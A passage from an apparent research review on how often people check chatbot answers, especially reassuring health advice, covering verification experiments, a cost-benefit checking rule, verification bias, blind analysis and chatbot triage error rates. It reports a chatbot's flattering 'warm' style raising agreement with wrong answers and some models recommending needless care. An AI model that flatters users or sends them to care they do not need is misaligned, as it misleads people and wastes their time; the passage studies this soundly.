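The gap is very large, but some gap is expected, because someone whose choice the AI has just endorsed has no new reason to change it. The 45.7% is more informative because it shows that people often gave up their own view after hearing two or three sentences from the AI. The researchers didn't score any diagnosis as correct, so the figure doesn't show whether changing their minds made people's answers better or worse.

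Neither figure measures the effect of good or bad news. The patients were invented, so no diagnosis was welcome or unwelcome to the person making it, and the researchers didn't vary how serious the recommended disease was. Good news can also contradict what a person already believes. If an AI tells a man that his chest pain is heartburn, that is good news whether he suspected heartburn or feared a heart attack, but it agrees with him only in the first case.

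Still, the experiment suggests how people could accept all-clears too easily without wanting them to be true. Most people expect to be healthy, so an all-clear will usually match what they already believe. When the AI agreed with people, their confidence rose from 4.46 to 5.42, and they took an average of 2.7 seconds to give their final answer, compared with 6.0 seconds when it disagreed. They may have spent the extra time thinking, though they had no other source to check.

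When the AI disagreed, average confidence hardly changed, falling from 4.42 to 4.34. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues take this as evidence of confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to evidence that supports one's existing beliefs. They argue that an unbiased person would lose about as much confidence after disagreement as she gained after agreement. But the average includes people who switched to the AI's diagnosis and were then rating their confidence in a different answer. Among those who kept their own diagnosis, confidence fell by 0.36 points. Even that drop may understate the effect of disagreement, because the people whose confidence the AI shook most had probably switched.

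## How often do people check a chatbot's answer, and what prompts them?

An experiment recorded the web pages people opened while answering trivia questions with a chatbot. They consulted other sources for about 62% of its answers. Most people checked either every answer or none, and they checked right and wrong answers about equally often. None of the answers was good or bad news for the person reading it. Health surveys cover questions that people care about more, but they record only whether people later saw a doctor, not what the AI had told them.

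### An experiment that recorded checks

*The Decision to Verify*, by Mert Yazan and two colleagues, reports an experiment with 199 people. Each answered six multiple-choice questions on subjects such as forests, man-eating animals and the right to internet access. Each question appeared with a chatbot's answer, and three of the six answers were wrong. People could ask the chatbot more questions, click a button to search Google, or use any other source. A browser extension recorded the address of every page they visited.

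| | On an average question | At least once in six questions |
|---|---|---|
| Opened any web page | 62% | 72% |
| Opened a page that wasn't an AI tool | 55% | 68% |
| Opened another AI tool or an AI summary | 22% | 41% |
| Sent the chatbot a message | 22% | 40% |

Asking the same chatbot again isn't an independent check, so the last row doesn't count as checking. Only 13% of people did none of these things on any question.

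People probably check less often than this in ordinary life, because every question came with a search button and everyone knew the extension was recording them. Most people who began the survey left when they learned they would have to install the extension, so those who stayed may not be typical.

Not counting AI tools, 82 people opened a web page for all six questions, 63 never opened one, and only 54 looked up some answers but not others. If everyone had had the same 55% chance of checking each answer, about six people would have checked all of them and about two would have checked none.

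People described themselves as more selective than this. When asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 said or implied that they checked under certain conditions, and many mentioned intuition, such as an answer sounding wrong. Some of them may have found all six answers doubtful. But people were no more likely to look up a wrong answer than a right one, so intuition doesn't seem to have helped them find the errors.

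People who trusted chatbots less were much more likely to check. The researchers call their measure of trust "prior trust", but they took it after the task. People who found mistakes while checking could easily have come to trust chatbots less, so checking may have caused some of the distrust. The published coefficients also imply that trust accounts for only about a fifth of the differences between people in how readily they opened pages other than AI tools.

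People who opened more web pages to check the chatbot's answers were not detectably more accurate, probably because the researchers had picked questions on which web sources conflict. One question was which animals other than primates were the first to recognize themselves in a mirror. The answer is bottlenose dolphins, based on a 2001 study, but a 2006 study of Asian elephants is better known, and several sources wrongly call it the first. Someone who looked up the chatbot's wrong answer, elephants, could easily have found a page that confirmed it.

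People who consulted other AI tools more were more accurate overall, but a given person did no better on the questions where they used those tools more than usual. The advantage may therefore come from the kind of person who consults several AI tools rather than from the extra answers.

### Warmth and agreement

The researchers also randomly varied the chatbot's tone. The warm version began with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to explore the topic further. Warmth made no detectable difference to whether people checked, but it roughly doubled the odds that they agreed with a wrong answer, although this estimate is imprecise (95% interval 1.1 to 3.9 times).

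Yazan and colleagues emphasize the warm style's effect on wrong answers, because its effect on right answers narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. But the two estimates are almost the same size. The warm style probably made people a little more likely to agree with the chatbot whether it was right or wrong, which does harm only when it is wrong. Few people seem to have noticed the style, since only seven mentioned it when explaining their decisions, and four of them held it against the chatbot.

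A chatbot may well use a warm tone when it tells a woman her mole looks harmless. In everyday use, it would then be hard to tell whether she accepted the answer because it was good news or because it was friendly.

Participants in this experiment had no reason to prefer one answer over another, so it can't show whether people check unwelcome answers more than welcome ones. If people checked health answers the same way, good or bad news could change the behaviour of only the minority who check some answers and not others. But people who never check an answer about elephants may still check one about cancer.

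### How effort affects checking

People check more when the evidence is easy to reach. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people an AI's verdicts on whether eight claims were true. Two documents containing the evidence were one click away in the same window. 64% of people opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened either. The paper cites earlier studies in which people clicked links to outside sources only 10% to 28% of the time.

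Convenience is probably only part of the reason. The participants' entire task was to assess the AI, since they had to decide whether to use its verdict or call for more research, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about a mole wants to know about the mole.

People checked less when the AI gave a written explanation. When it gave only its verdict and how certain it was, 83% of people opened all the documents, compared with between 55% and 57% when it also gave reasons. The researchers assigned people to these groups at random, so the explanations very likely caused the drop.

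Explanations can also make a check less effective. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to judge an AI's answers about three science articles, when about 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third an explanation written by an AI. The researchers told the third group that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was right. They had instructed that AI to justify the answer, but it sometimes pointed out the error anyway.

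The acceptance rates below are approximate, because they are worked out from the published averages.

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgment | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Right answers accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 26% | 19% | 59% |

People worked faster with the paragraphs and caught errors at least as well, but they rejected more correct answers. They were faster still with the explanations, but accepted more than half of the wrong answers. The study doesn't show how often people choose to check, because Irons and colleagues excluded cases where people hadn't opened enough of the material.

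Telling people how certain an AI is can also discourage them from checking its answers. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people difficult medical questions. People searched the web less and visited the provided links less when they saw an uncertainty score for each step of the AI's reasoning. In interviews for *When Should I Trust This?* by Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), one woman said that if a chatbot was very confident, she would assume it had already double-checked and that she didn't need to.

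People who doubt an answer are also less likely to reject it when doing so takes more effort. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, showed 2,784 people tables from companies' emissions reports and asked whether an AI had copied a figure correctly. Some people only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while others also had to type in the right one. Those who had to type marked fewer figures as incorrect and accepted more of the wrong ones.

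They also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy didn't fall, and in a simple comparison it was slightly higher (68% against 66%). The extra work seems to have made people want stronger grounds before they objected. The table was always on the screen, so the experiment measured whether people accepted a figure, not whether they went looking for evidence.

This could make people respond differently to good and bad news even if they don't care which they get. A woman who wants to challenge a chatbot's all-clear about a mole has to book an appointment it has just told her she doesn't need, while accepting the all-clear takes no effort. If the answer is alarming, accepting it means booking the appointment, and ignoring it takes no effort. If the result carries over, effort would make people slower both to challenge an all-clear and to act on an alarm.

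Beck's experiment also helps show whether distrust leads to checking or the reverse. For 1,230 of the participants, Beck and colleagues had measured attitudes to AI a week before the task, so the task couldn't have caused those attitudes. People with less favourable attitudes caught more of the AI's errors, but they also rejected more of its correct figures. Offering a bonus for accuracy made no meaningful difference, and neither did making the AI's first three figures all correct or all wrong.

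### The reasons people give for checking

In the interview and survey material of *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verified a chatbot's output and 51% said they did so selectively. One wrote, "I only verify them if the answers seem wrong or unclear to me". Another was more likely to check when a mistake would matter, when he couldn't judge the answer from his own knowledge, and when the answer seemed illogical.

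The reasons for checking an answer conflict when a chatbot gives a mole the all-clear. People have reason to check because a mistake could be fatal and most people can't judge a mole themselves. But someone who expects to be healthy is unlikely to find an all-clear suspicious. If they check only suspicious answers, they would check more alarms than all-clears, whatever they hoped to hear.

People seem warier of medical answers in general. In an experiment with 5,151 people, Warren and colleagues varied whether a chatbot answered a question about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Participants were sceptical of the medical answers whether or not they came with sources or a statement of confidence. But the researchers measured scepticism with ratings of accuracy and trust, which don't show whether people would have checked the medical answers more. People could also be equally wary of alarming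 and reassuring medical answers.

Most studies of chatbot errors don't examine whether people check the answers. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed research relevant to chatbots that companies and other organizations provide, such as an airline's customer-service assistant. They distinguish between being sceptical of an answer, checking it, and letting it affect a decision. All 18 studies in their summary table examined the effect on decisions, but only six examined checking and two examined scepticism. None compared how people treated different kinds of content.

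The review found that cited sources and visible inconsistencies in the AI's reasoning made people less likely to accept wrong answers. Explanations alone made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Describing where an AI tends to fail helped people detect its errors, while general warnings that it can make mistakes had weak and mixed effects. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that sources work because they make checking easier, whereas an explanation may just make an answer feel complete.

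### What health surveys leave out

KFF (2026), a health policy organization, polled 1,343 American adults in early 2026 and found that 29% had used AI for advice about their physical health in the past year. Of those, 58% (with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points) said they later followed up with a doctor or other health professional.

Seeing a doctor can be a good check on an AI's answer, but many of these people may have been going anyway. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* (Raynes and Maese) reports a Gallup survey of more than 5,500 adults in late 2025, in which 59% of those who had recently used AI for health information said they used it for research before seeing a doctor. Some of the people in the KFF poll who didn't follow up may have wanted to. Among those who had used AI for physical or mental health advice, 19% said a major reason they used it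 was that they couldn't afford a health professional.

Gallup also asked whether AI advice had led people to skip a visit they would otherwise have made, and 14% of those who had used AI for health information in the past 30 days said it had. Raynes and Maese estimate that this represents 14 million adults. That total is hard to reconcile with West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026), which reports that about 66 million adults have ever used AI for health advice. Even if all of them had used it recently, 14% would be about 9 million.

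Whichever total is right, many of the skipped visits may have been unnecessary, while others may have followed false reassurance from the AI. The survey can't distinguish them, because it didn't record what was wrong with people or what the AI told them.

The KFF figure has the same problem. Suppose that, of 1,000 people who asked an AI about a symptom, 600 got a reassuring answer and 400 got an alarming one. If everyone with an alarming answer saw a doctor and 30% of the others did, 580 people would have gone. The total would also be 580 if 58% of each group went, so the poll result is consistent with a very large difference between good and bad news or with no difference.

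Knowing what the AI said would help, but it wouldn't isolate motivated scepticism, because a reassured person has less reason to see a doctor, as with the SkinVision users.

In a later poll by KFF (2026), conducted in May, 36% of people who used social media for health information said they followed up with a doctor to verify it at least most of the time. The poll didn't put this question to people who used AI, but 69% of those who used AI for health information at least monthly were confident that they could tell whether the information was true. People who feel able to spot a false answer may see less need to check one that sounds right.

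A brief search of preprints found no experiment that randomly assigned people good or bad news from a chatbot and recorded whether they checked it. The search didn't cover medical or psychology journals, so one may exist. Lee's experiment randomly assigned people good or bad news in the form of invented investment predictions, but they had nothing to check the predictions against. In the experiments here that recorded checks, the questions were about trivia, public claims or general medical facts, and people had no personal reason to prefer one answer.

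## When is it a mistake to check bad news more than good?

Checking bad news more than good is often sensible, because most alarms about a rare problem are false and nearly all the all-clears are true. It becomes a mistake when people skip checking all-clears even though misses are common or harmful enough to justify it. Even when it is sensible, people who mostly check alarms get a distorted idea of which errors a tool makes.

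### The checking rule

A check is worth making if

chance that the answer is wrong × chance that the check catches the error × loss averted by catching it > cost of the check.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) uses a version of this rule to model workers who hand tasks to an AI. In the model, catching an error avoids only part of the loss it would cause, because the worker still has to redo the task and may get it wrong. Similarly, if the woman with melanoma had a dermatologist check her all-clear, she would avoid only the harm of finding the cancer late.

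Under the rule, good and bad news need different amounts of checking only if they differ in one of these four quantities, and they usually differ a lot in the first.

Suppose 10,000 people use a tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity to screen for a disease that 1% of them have. The tool catches 90 of the 100 people with the disease and misses 10. It also raises a false alarm for 990 of the 9,900 healthy people. The second column below repeats the calculation for a group in which 20% have the disease, as might be true of people who already have symptoms.

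| | 1% have the disease | 20% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 1,080 | 2,600 |
| False alarms | 990 (92% of alarms) | 800 (31%) |
| All-clears | 8,920 | 7,400 |
| False reassurances | 10 (0.11% of all-clears) | 200 (2.7%) |

In the screening group, someone would have to check 892 all-clears to find one missed case, even if the check never failed. Checking all-clears is therefore worthwhile only if missing a case is more than about 890 times as bad as having to do a check. Checking alarms is worthwhile even if acting on a false one is only 1.1 times as bad as having to do a check. In the group with symptoms, one all-clear in 37 is wrong, so the threshold for checking all-clears falls to about 37.

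A less reliable check raises these thresholds. If it catches only half the misses, a miss has to be about 1,780 times as bad as a check in the first group and 74 times as bad in the second. Chatbots can miss the same cancers, which is one reason not to treat a second chatbot as a cheap substitute for a doctor.

A missed cancer could exceed the threshold of 890, meaning it would be more than 890 times as bad as an appointment with a dermatologist. If an appointment costs someone $150 in fees and lost time, 890 appointments cost about $134,000, and many people would put a much higher value on avoiding an early death. Those people should see a dermatologist even without using the tool, because their risk before the test is 1 in 100, which justifies a check if a miss is more than 100 times as bad as a check. An all-clear is a reason to skip the appointment only if a miss is between 100 and 890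 times as bad as a check. For people with symptoms, the range is 5 to 37.

### Why symptoms change the answer

Doctors have long used similar reasoning to decide when to order a test. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. The doctor should leave the patient untreated if the probability is below the lower threshold and treat without further tests if it is above the upper one. A test is worthwhile only between the two thresholds, where its result could change the decision.

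Suppose that missing the disease is 500 times as bad as having to do a check, treating a healthy person is 20 times as bad as having to do one, and the check is always right. A check is then worth doing when the chance of disease is between 0.2% and 95%. In the screening group, the chance is 0.11% after an all-clear and 8.3% after an alarm, so people should check only the alarms. In the group with symptoms, the chance is 2.7% after an all-clear and 69% after an alarm, so they should check both.

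Someone who checks only bad news would be right in the first group and wrong in the second, although the tool and the stakes are the same. The asymmetry is therefore often rational in screening and less so for people who already have symptoms. (A tool may also be more sensitive in people with symptoms, whose disease may be more advanced, which would make their all-clears somewhat safer than in this example.)

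The rule also applies to second and third checks. Suppose that checking an alarm exposes 95% of false alarms and never dismisses a real case. If people with symptoms check all 2,600 alarms once, 1,840 alarms remain, of which 40 (2.2%) are false. An unchecked all-clear is then more likely to be wrong than a checked alarm. So even if a false alarm were as harmful as a miss, it would be a mistake to keep rechecking bad news while never checking good news.

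In the screening group, by contrast, 35% of alarms confirmed by one check would still be false, so a second check could easily be worthwhile.

### Misjudging the risk

People can follow the rule and still check too little if they underestimate how often all-clears are wrong. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) calculated how much a worker who checks an AI's drafts loses through such mistakes. In his main example, finding an error takes five minutes on average and fixing it takes ten, while missing one wastes ten hours. Checking then saves time on average if more than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error.

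If errors are fairly common (more than 8.5% of drafts), a worker who thinks they are ten times rarer than they are saves about 12 minutes per draft, but the errors he misses leave him 33.5 minutes worse off overall. A worker who thinks errors are ten times more common than they are loses only seven minutes, all from unnecessary checking. So when the error rate is uncertain, it is safer to guess too high. Hope would tend to make people guess too low when an AI reports no errors. The size of the loss depends on Lijo's assumptions about how quickly people find errors.

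Lijo also tested the model on an AI reviewer that compared drafts with company filings. When he told the reviewer that errors were a tenth as common as they really were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each draft. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of drafts, compared with none when it had the true rate. We can learn little about people from this experiment, because the reviewer was an AI whose instructions stated the costs.

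The right amount of checking also depends on who bears the loss. Suppose the harm from a missed disease is 500 times the burden of a check for the patient, but only 20 times for the person reviewing the AI's answer, perhaps through embarrassment or paperwork. When 2.7% of all-clears are wrong, a perfect check prevents an expected harm of 13.5 times its burden for the patient but only about half its burden for the reviewer. A reviewer who considers only her own interests will skip the check even if she is unbiased and judges the risk correctly. Huang and colleagues show that workers in their model can rationally check less than their employer wants. They also find that a small difference in workers' ability to spot errors can separate those who check from those who don't check at all.

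### What people learn from one-sided checks

Suppose a clinic uses the tool on the 10,000 people in the screening group. It checks every alarm and a randomly chosen 5% of the all-clears, which seems generous given how rarely they are wrong. On average, it would find:

| | Has the disease | Doesn't have it |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm, checked | 90 | 990 |
| All-clear, checked | 0.5 | 445.5 |
| All-clear, not checked | 9.5 | 8,464.5 |

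The clinic can't see how the last row divides. If it calculates the tool's accuracy from only the cases it checked, sensitivity will appear to be 99.4% (90 of 90.5) and specificity 31% (445.5 of 1,435.5), when both are really 90%. Its staff would conclude that the tool often raises false alarms and almost never misses a case.

This is partial verification bias, as in the earlier mole example, and checking a few all-clears hasn't removed it. The staff could easily respond by trusting all-clears more and checking even fewer, which would make the tool's misses still harder to find.

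The distortion can be large in real studies. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) analysed data from 2,688 patients who had a heart scan for coronary artery disease. Doctors checked the result with a more invasive test in 30% of patients with an abnormal scan but only 3.5% of those with a normal one. Among the patients they checked, the scan appeared to have 97.5% sensitivity and 14.4% specificity.

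Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction in 1983 that assumes unchecked people with a given result have the disease as often as checked people with the same result. For the clinic, each checked all-clear counts as 20, so 0.5 misses become 10 and 445.5 correct all-clears become 8,910. The corrected sensitivity is 90 / (90 + 10), or 90%, and the corrected specificity is 8,910 / (8,910 + 990), also 90%. For the heart scan, the same method lowers the sensitivity to 81.9% and raises the specificity to 59.2%.

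### When the correction fails

The clinic's corrected sensitivity can't match the true figure of 90%, because the sample of all-clears would have to contain half a miss. There is a 60% chance that the sample contains none of the ten misses, which would give a corrected sensitivity of 100%. Finding one miss would give 82%, and finding two would give 69%.

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) identifies this problem in published research. One study of a cervical cancer test reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because the researchers had found no misses among the patients they checked. A single miss would have reduced the figure to 70%. Screening is especially prone to this problem because it involves many healthy people and few misses.

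If a clinic checks 446 all-clears and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 0.7% of all-clears are wrong, which would still allow for about 60 missed cases among the 8,920. To be equally confident that no more than one in 892 is wrong, it would need to check about 2,670 without finding an error.

The correction also fails if the people who check their all-clears differ from those who don't. A woman whose mole has started to bleed is more likely to see a doctor after an all-clear than someone with no symptoms, and her all-clear is more likely to be wrong. In the heart-scan data, 11% of the normal scans that doctors checked were wrong, and the Begg and Greenes method applies the same rate to the rest. Arifin and Yusof also tried a method in which doctors' decisions to check can depend on whether the patient really had the disease, and estimated that 30% of normal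 scans were wrong. Nobody knows the true condition of the unchecked patients, so the data can't show which assumption is right.

Waiting to see whether symptoms appear is a kind of check, but it can create a different bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of a lung scan for blood clots in which only 57 of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal results had the standard confirmatory test. For the others, the researchers relied on whether a clot showed up later. If the check on good news is weaker than the check on bad news, a test can appear both more sensitive and more specific than it is. Someone who concludes that an app was right about her mole because nothing has happened yet may be making the same mistake.

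People who don't want to use a statistical correction can keep separate records of the alarms and all-clears they check. If they choose which to check using only the tool's answer, the share of right answers in each record is unbiased, according to *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*. The clinic would see that about 8% of its alarms and nearly all of its checked all-clears were right.

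Random checks also help detect changes in a tool's reliability. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses an easily computed score to decide whether to accept an AI's answer, reject it or send it for a more reliable check. The system also sends a small random share of the answers it would have accepted for the reliable check. Without these random checks, it could start accepting nearly everything with no evidence that its errors had increased. When a random check finds an error, the system gives that error extra weight to represent errors in the answers it didn't check, much as each checked all-clear represents 20 in the clinic.

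In a test on Sudoku puzzles, the system solved 43.1% with 2.87 reliable checks per puzzle, compared with 44.2% and 5.32 checks when it checked every step. The saving depends on an informative score that takes little compute. On harder mathematics problems, the system lost more accuracy and saved less.

So a check that doesn't look worth the effort under the checking rule can still be worthwhile for what the user learns from it. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) makes a similar point about AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps. As errors become rarer, an occasional check is less likely to catch one, but it still helps users match their trust to the system's reliability. This argument is stronger for a clinic that will use a tool thousands of times than for someone asking about one mole.

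### How physicists hide results from themselves

Scientists can distort their results by looking for errors only when they dislike the answer. In *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics*, Barlow describes how physicists commonly compare a new measurement with the accepted value and, if the two disagree, search their analysis for bugs. They usually find some, and they keep fixing them until the result agrees. The mistake is to stop at that point, when other bugs may remain.

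Suppose the accepted value of some quantity is 10 and the true value is 12. An analysis has one bug that adds 3 and another that subtracts 2, so it gives 13. The physicists are suspicious, find the first bug and fix it. The result is now 10, which matches the accepted value, so they publish. The fix was right, but the remaining bug hides the error in the accepted value.

It is hard to tell how often this happens. In *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics*, Roodman points to a set of measurements of the ratio of two particles' lifetimes. The measurements agree so closely, given their stated uncertainties, that chance would produce such agreement only 1.5% of the time. But someone looking for suspicious sets of measurements will find a few by chance. *Blind analysis in Physics experiments* (2023) examines four other quantities whose accepted values shifted and finds no clear sign of bias, because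 the big shifts came when new techniques made the measurements much more accurate.

The usual remedy is blind analysis, in which researchers finish checking their work before they see the answer. In an early example from the 1930s, the physicist Frank Dunnington needed to know an angle in his apparatus to calculate a property of the electron. He asked his machinist to pick an angle near 340 degrees, and measured it accurately only when he was ready to publish. Physicists now often have a computer add a secret number to the result. In one experiment that Roodman describes, the computer might also have reversed the sign, so the researchers couldn't tell whether a correction had moved the result up or down.

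In *Measurement of Ω_m, Ω_Λ from a blind analysis of Type Ia supernovae*, Conley, Goldhaber and colleagues added secret offsets to their estimates of how much matter and dark energy the universe contains. They could still see how well each supernova fitted the overall pattern, so they could look for errors without knowing the answer. When they removed the offsets, their best estimates were 1.26 for matter and 2.20 for dark energy, far from the values of about 0.3 and 0.7 that other evidence suggested. The uncertainties were large, and the data still broadly supported an accelerating universe. If they had seen these figures earlier, they might well have kept looking for bugs until the figures looked more normal.

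Blinding can make errors harder to find and prevent researchers from studying unexpected events in the hidden data, according to *Blind analysis in Physics experiments*. Physicists still have a reason to use it, even though it seems to conflict with the rule that surprising results deserve more checking because they are more likely to be wrong. Physicists repeat a measurement partly to find out whether the accepted value is right. If they correct only the results that disagree with that value, later agreement is poor evidence for it.

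A patient has less reason to ignore how common a disease is, because that evidence helps her make the right decision about her own case. She also can't hide a chatbot's answer from herself and still use it. But she can decide what to do before she asks. If her mole has changed shape, for instance, she can book an appointment first and use the chatbot's answer only to decide whether to ask for an earlier one.

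## How often are AI systems' reassuring answers wrong?

The newest chatbots recognize most medical emergencies in written test cases. They do worse with people who need an ordinary appointment or who have left out an important fact. There is no single error rate, because results depend heavily on the model, the cases and how researchers score the answers. Most of the evidence comes from tests of triage, which means deciding how urgently someone needs care. A triage answer can be falsely reassuring even if it recommends care, for instance by telling someone with an emergency to see a doctor tomorrow.

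### The test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. That month, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, gave it 60 written cases. Each case came in 16 versions, which varied the patient's race and gender, whether the patient had trouble getting care, and whether a friend or relative had played the symptoms down. For each of the 960 prompts, the tool had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department.

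The AI system recommended something less urgent than the emergency department for 33 of 64 emergencies (52%). It also told people to see a doctor in 83 of the 128 prompts (65%) where staying at home was right.

The 52% comes from only two conditions, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, the tool missed none in 128 answers. Across all six conditions, it missed the emergency in 17% of answers.

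When the tool missed an emergency, it told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), a press release from the researchers' institution, it often named the danger signs in its explanation and still reassured the patient. Several of its answers about asthma cited the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as a reassuring sign.

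The 52% is also a share of emergencies, not of reassuring answers. The published tables contain enough data to estimate roughly how often the reassuring answers were wrong. In the cases with one correct answer, the tool told people to stay at home 53 to 55 times, and 8 to 10 of those answers (15% to 18%) were wrong. Most of the people wrongly told to stay at home needed a routine appointment, and none had an emergency. The tool advised seeing a doctor in all 32 versions of one case, which described a growing mole.

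### The dispute over the test's format

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) replied in March with *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, and have since added a second study. They object that Ramaswamy's prompts resembled an exam. The prompts required the tool to choose one of four letters, even if it would normally ask a question first.

In their first study, the researchers tested five models on 17 cases they had written with the help of AI. The models chose the right level of urgency 64% of the time in the exam format, where they had to pick a letter, and 70% when they answered ordinary patient messages in their own words. The format mattered most in the asthma case. In the exam format, GPT-5.2 chose emergency care in 4 of 25 attempts, Gemini 3 Flash in 6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. All three recommended it every time when they answered in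 their own words. Two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats.

The second study used Ramaswamy's own 60 cases with six models, and the overall result reversed:

| Format | Acceptable answers, all cases | Emergencies given a less urgent answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, one letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original wording, free answer | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient's wording, free answer | 78.7% | 50% |
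| Patient's wording, one letter | 84.4% | 21% |

This time, the models did worst when they answered patients' messages freely, but the graders had classed the advice in every emergency "miss" as seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. For ketoacidosis, the models typically told the patient to check their blood sugar now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the reading was high or they couldn't check. The graders, themselves AI models, had to reduce this advice to one letter. Fraile Navarro and colleagues have withdrawn their earlier general claim that natural conversation fixes models' triage errors.

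The models wrote a new answer in each format, so the researchers can't tell whether results differed between formats because the models gave different advice or because the graders scored similar advice differently. The researchers also couldn't test ChatGPT Health itself, which wasn't available in their region.

The reply shows convincingly that 52% is not a stable rate for chatbots in general, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT Health's answers were safe. Someone with ketoacidosis who reads "see a doctor within 24–48 hours" may well wait, even if the tool would have answered differently in a freer format. The asthma cases are more doubtful, because the doctor who reviewed answers for the reply didn't agree that those patients needed to go to the emergency department.

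### Newer models

ChatGPT Health's misses may have had less to do with recognizing emergencies than with how likely an emergency had to be before it recommended hospital. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) tested several models on Ramaswamy's cases in July, including GPT-5-mini, reportedly the model behind ChatGPT Health. They asked each model how likely the patient was to need emergency care and, separately, what the patient should do. Given one emergency and one non-emergency, every model rated the emergency as more likely to need emergency care at least 95% of the time.

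Under Meyer's rule for alarms, a system that treats a missed emergency as five times as bad as a needless referral should refer anyone with more than a one-in-six chance of an emergency. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini to treat misses as five or ten times as bad, it caught roughly 50% more emergencies without making more needless referrals. Lowering the threshold for referral would normally increase both, so the tool's original answers also seem to have been inconsistent with the model's own estimates.

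Three newer models, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5, caught 94% to 100% of the emergencies without any such instruction. They recommended the emergency department for 12% to 28% of the other patients, compared with about 10% for ChatGPT Health. These figures mean that about 7% of ChatGPT Health's "not an emergency" answers were wrong, compared with at most about 1% for the newer models. One case in nine was an emergency, and the emergencies were still only asthma and ketoacidosis.

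An August test by Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026), *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, covers more conditions, though all in urology. They gave 50 cases to six chatbots, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, three times each. Some of the patients played down their symptoms. Four chatbots recognized every emergency, and the worst, Claude, recognized 93%. Two urologists judged that 3.1% of the 900 answers contained a dangerous error.

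The chatbots were less reliable when the patient needed an ordinary appointment. DeepSeek, Qwen and Claude never sent anyone to the emergency department needlessly, so when they got one of these cases wrong, they must have told the patient to stay at home. Each did so in 12% to 21% of its answers to these cases. The woman with the melanoma needs an ordinary appointment, so a chatbot could get every emergency right and still give her the wrong advice.

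Results are worse in other specialties. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a test on breathing problems, found that ChatGPT-5.5 gave advice that was not urgent enough in 8% of high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%. *Large language models for late-life depression* found that ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese chatbot Doubao gave advice that was not urgent enough in 10% to 22% of answers, and too urgent in 8% to 11%.

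But some models lean towards caution instead. *The Potential of Large Language Models in Gynecologic Oncology Telephone Triage* found that ChatGPT was too cautious in 15% of cancer patients' cases and not cautious enough in 5%. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that most of the five older models they tested recommended unnecessary care more often than doctors did.

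A short instruction can also change whether a model leans toward reassurance or caution. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested 11 models on 269 patient messages, with and without an instruction to be brief, safe and focused on what to do. The table shows how often three of the models failed to recommend professional care that the patient needed, and how often they recommended it when the patient didn't need it or the model should first have asked for more information.

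| | Missed care, no instruction | Missed care, with instruction | Unneeded care, no instruction | Unneeded care, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23% | 5% | 43% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29% | 5% | 34% | 48% |
| Gemini Pro | 79% | 64% | 7% | 15% |

Without the instruction, GPT-5.5 did not recommend care in 104 answers, and 34 of those patients (33%) needed it. With the instruction, it did not recommend care in 61 answers, and 8 of those patients (13%) needed it. These percentages are high partly because more than half of the messages came from patients who needed care. The researchers also limited the length of the answers, which may have cut off some advice.

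### Treating missing facts as normal

A model may give false reassurance by assuming that anything the user hasn't mentioned is normal. Doctors estimate the danger of chest pain with the HEART score, in which 0 to 3 points means low risk and 4 to 6 means moderate risk. Suppose a patient has 2 points, but nobody has recorded the result of a blood test for heart damage, which can add up to 2 more. A system that treats the missing result as normal will call the risk low, even though the true score could be as high as 4, which is moderate risk.

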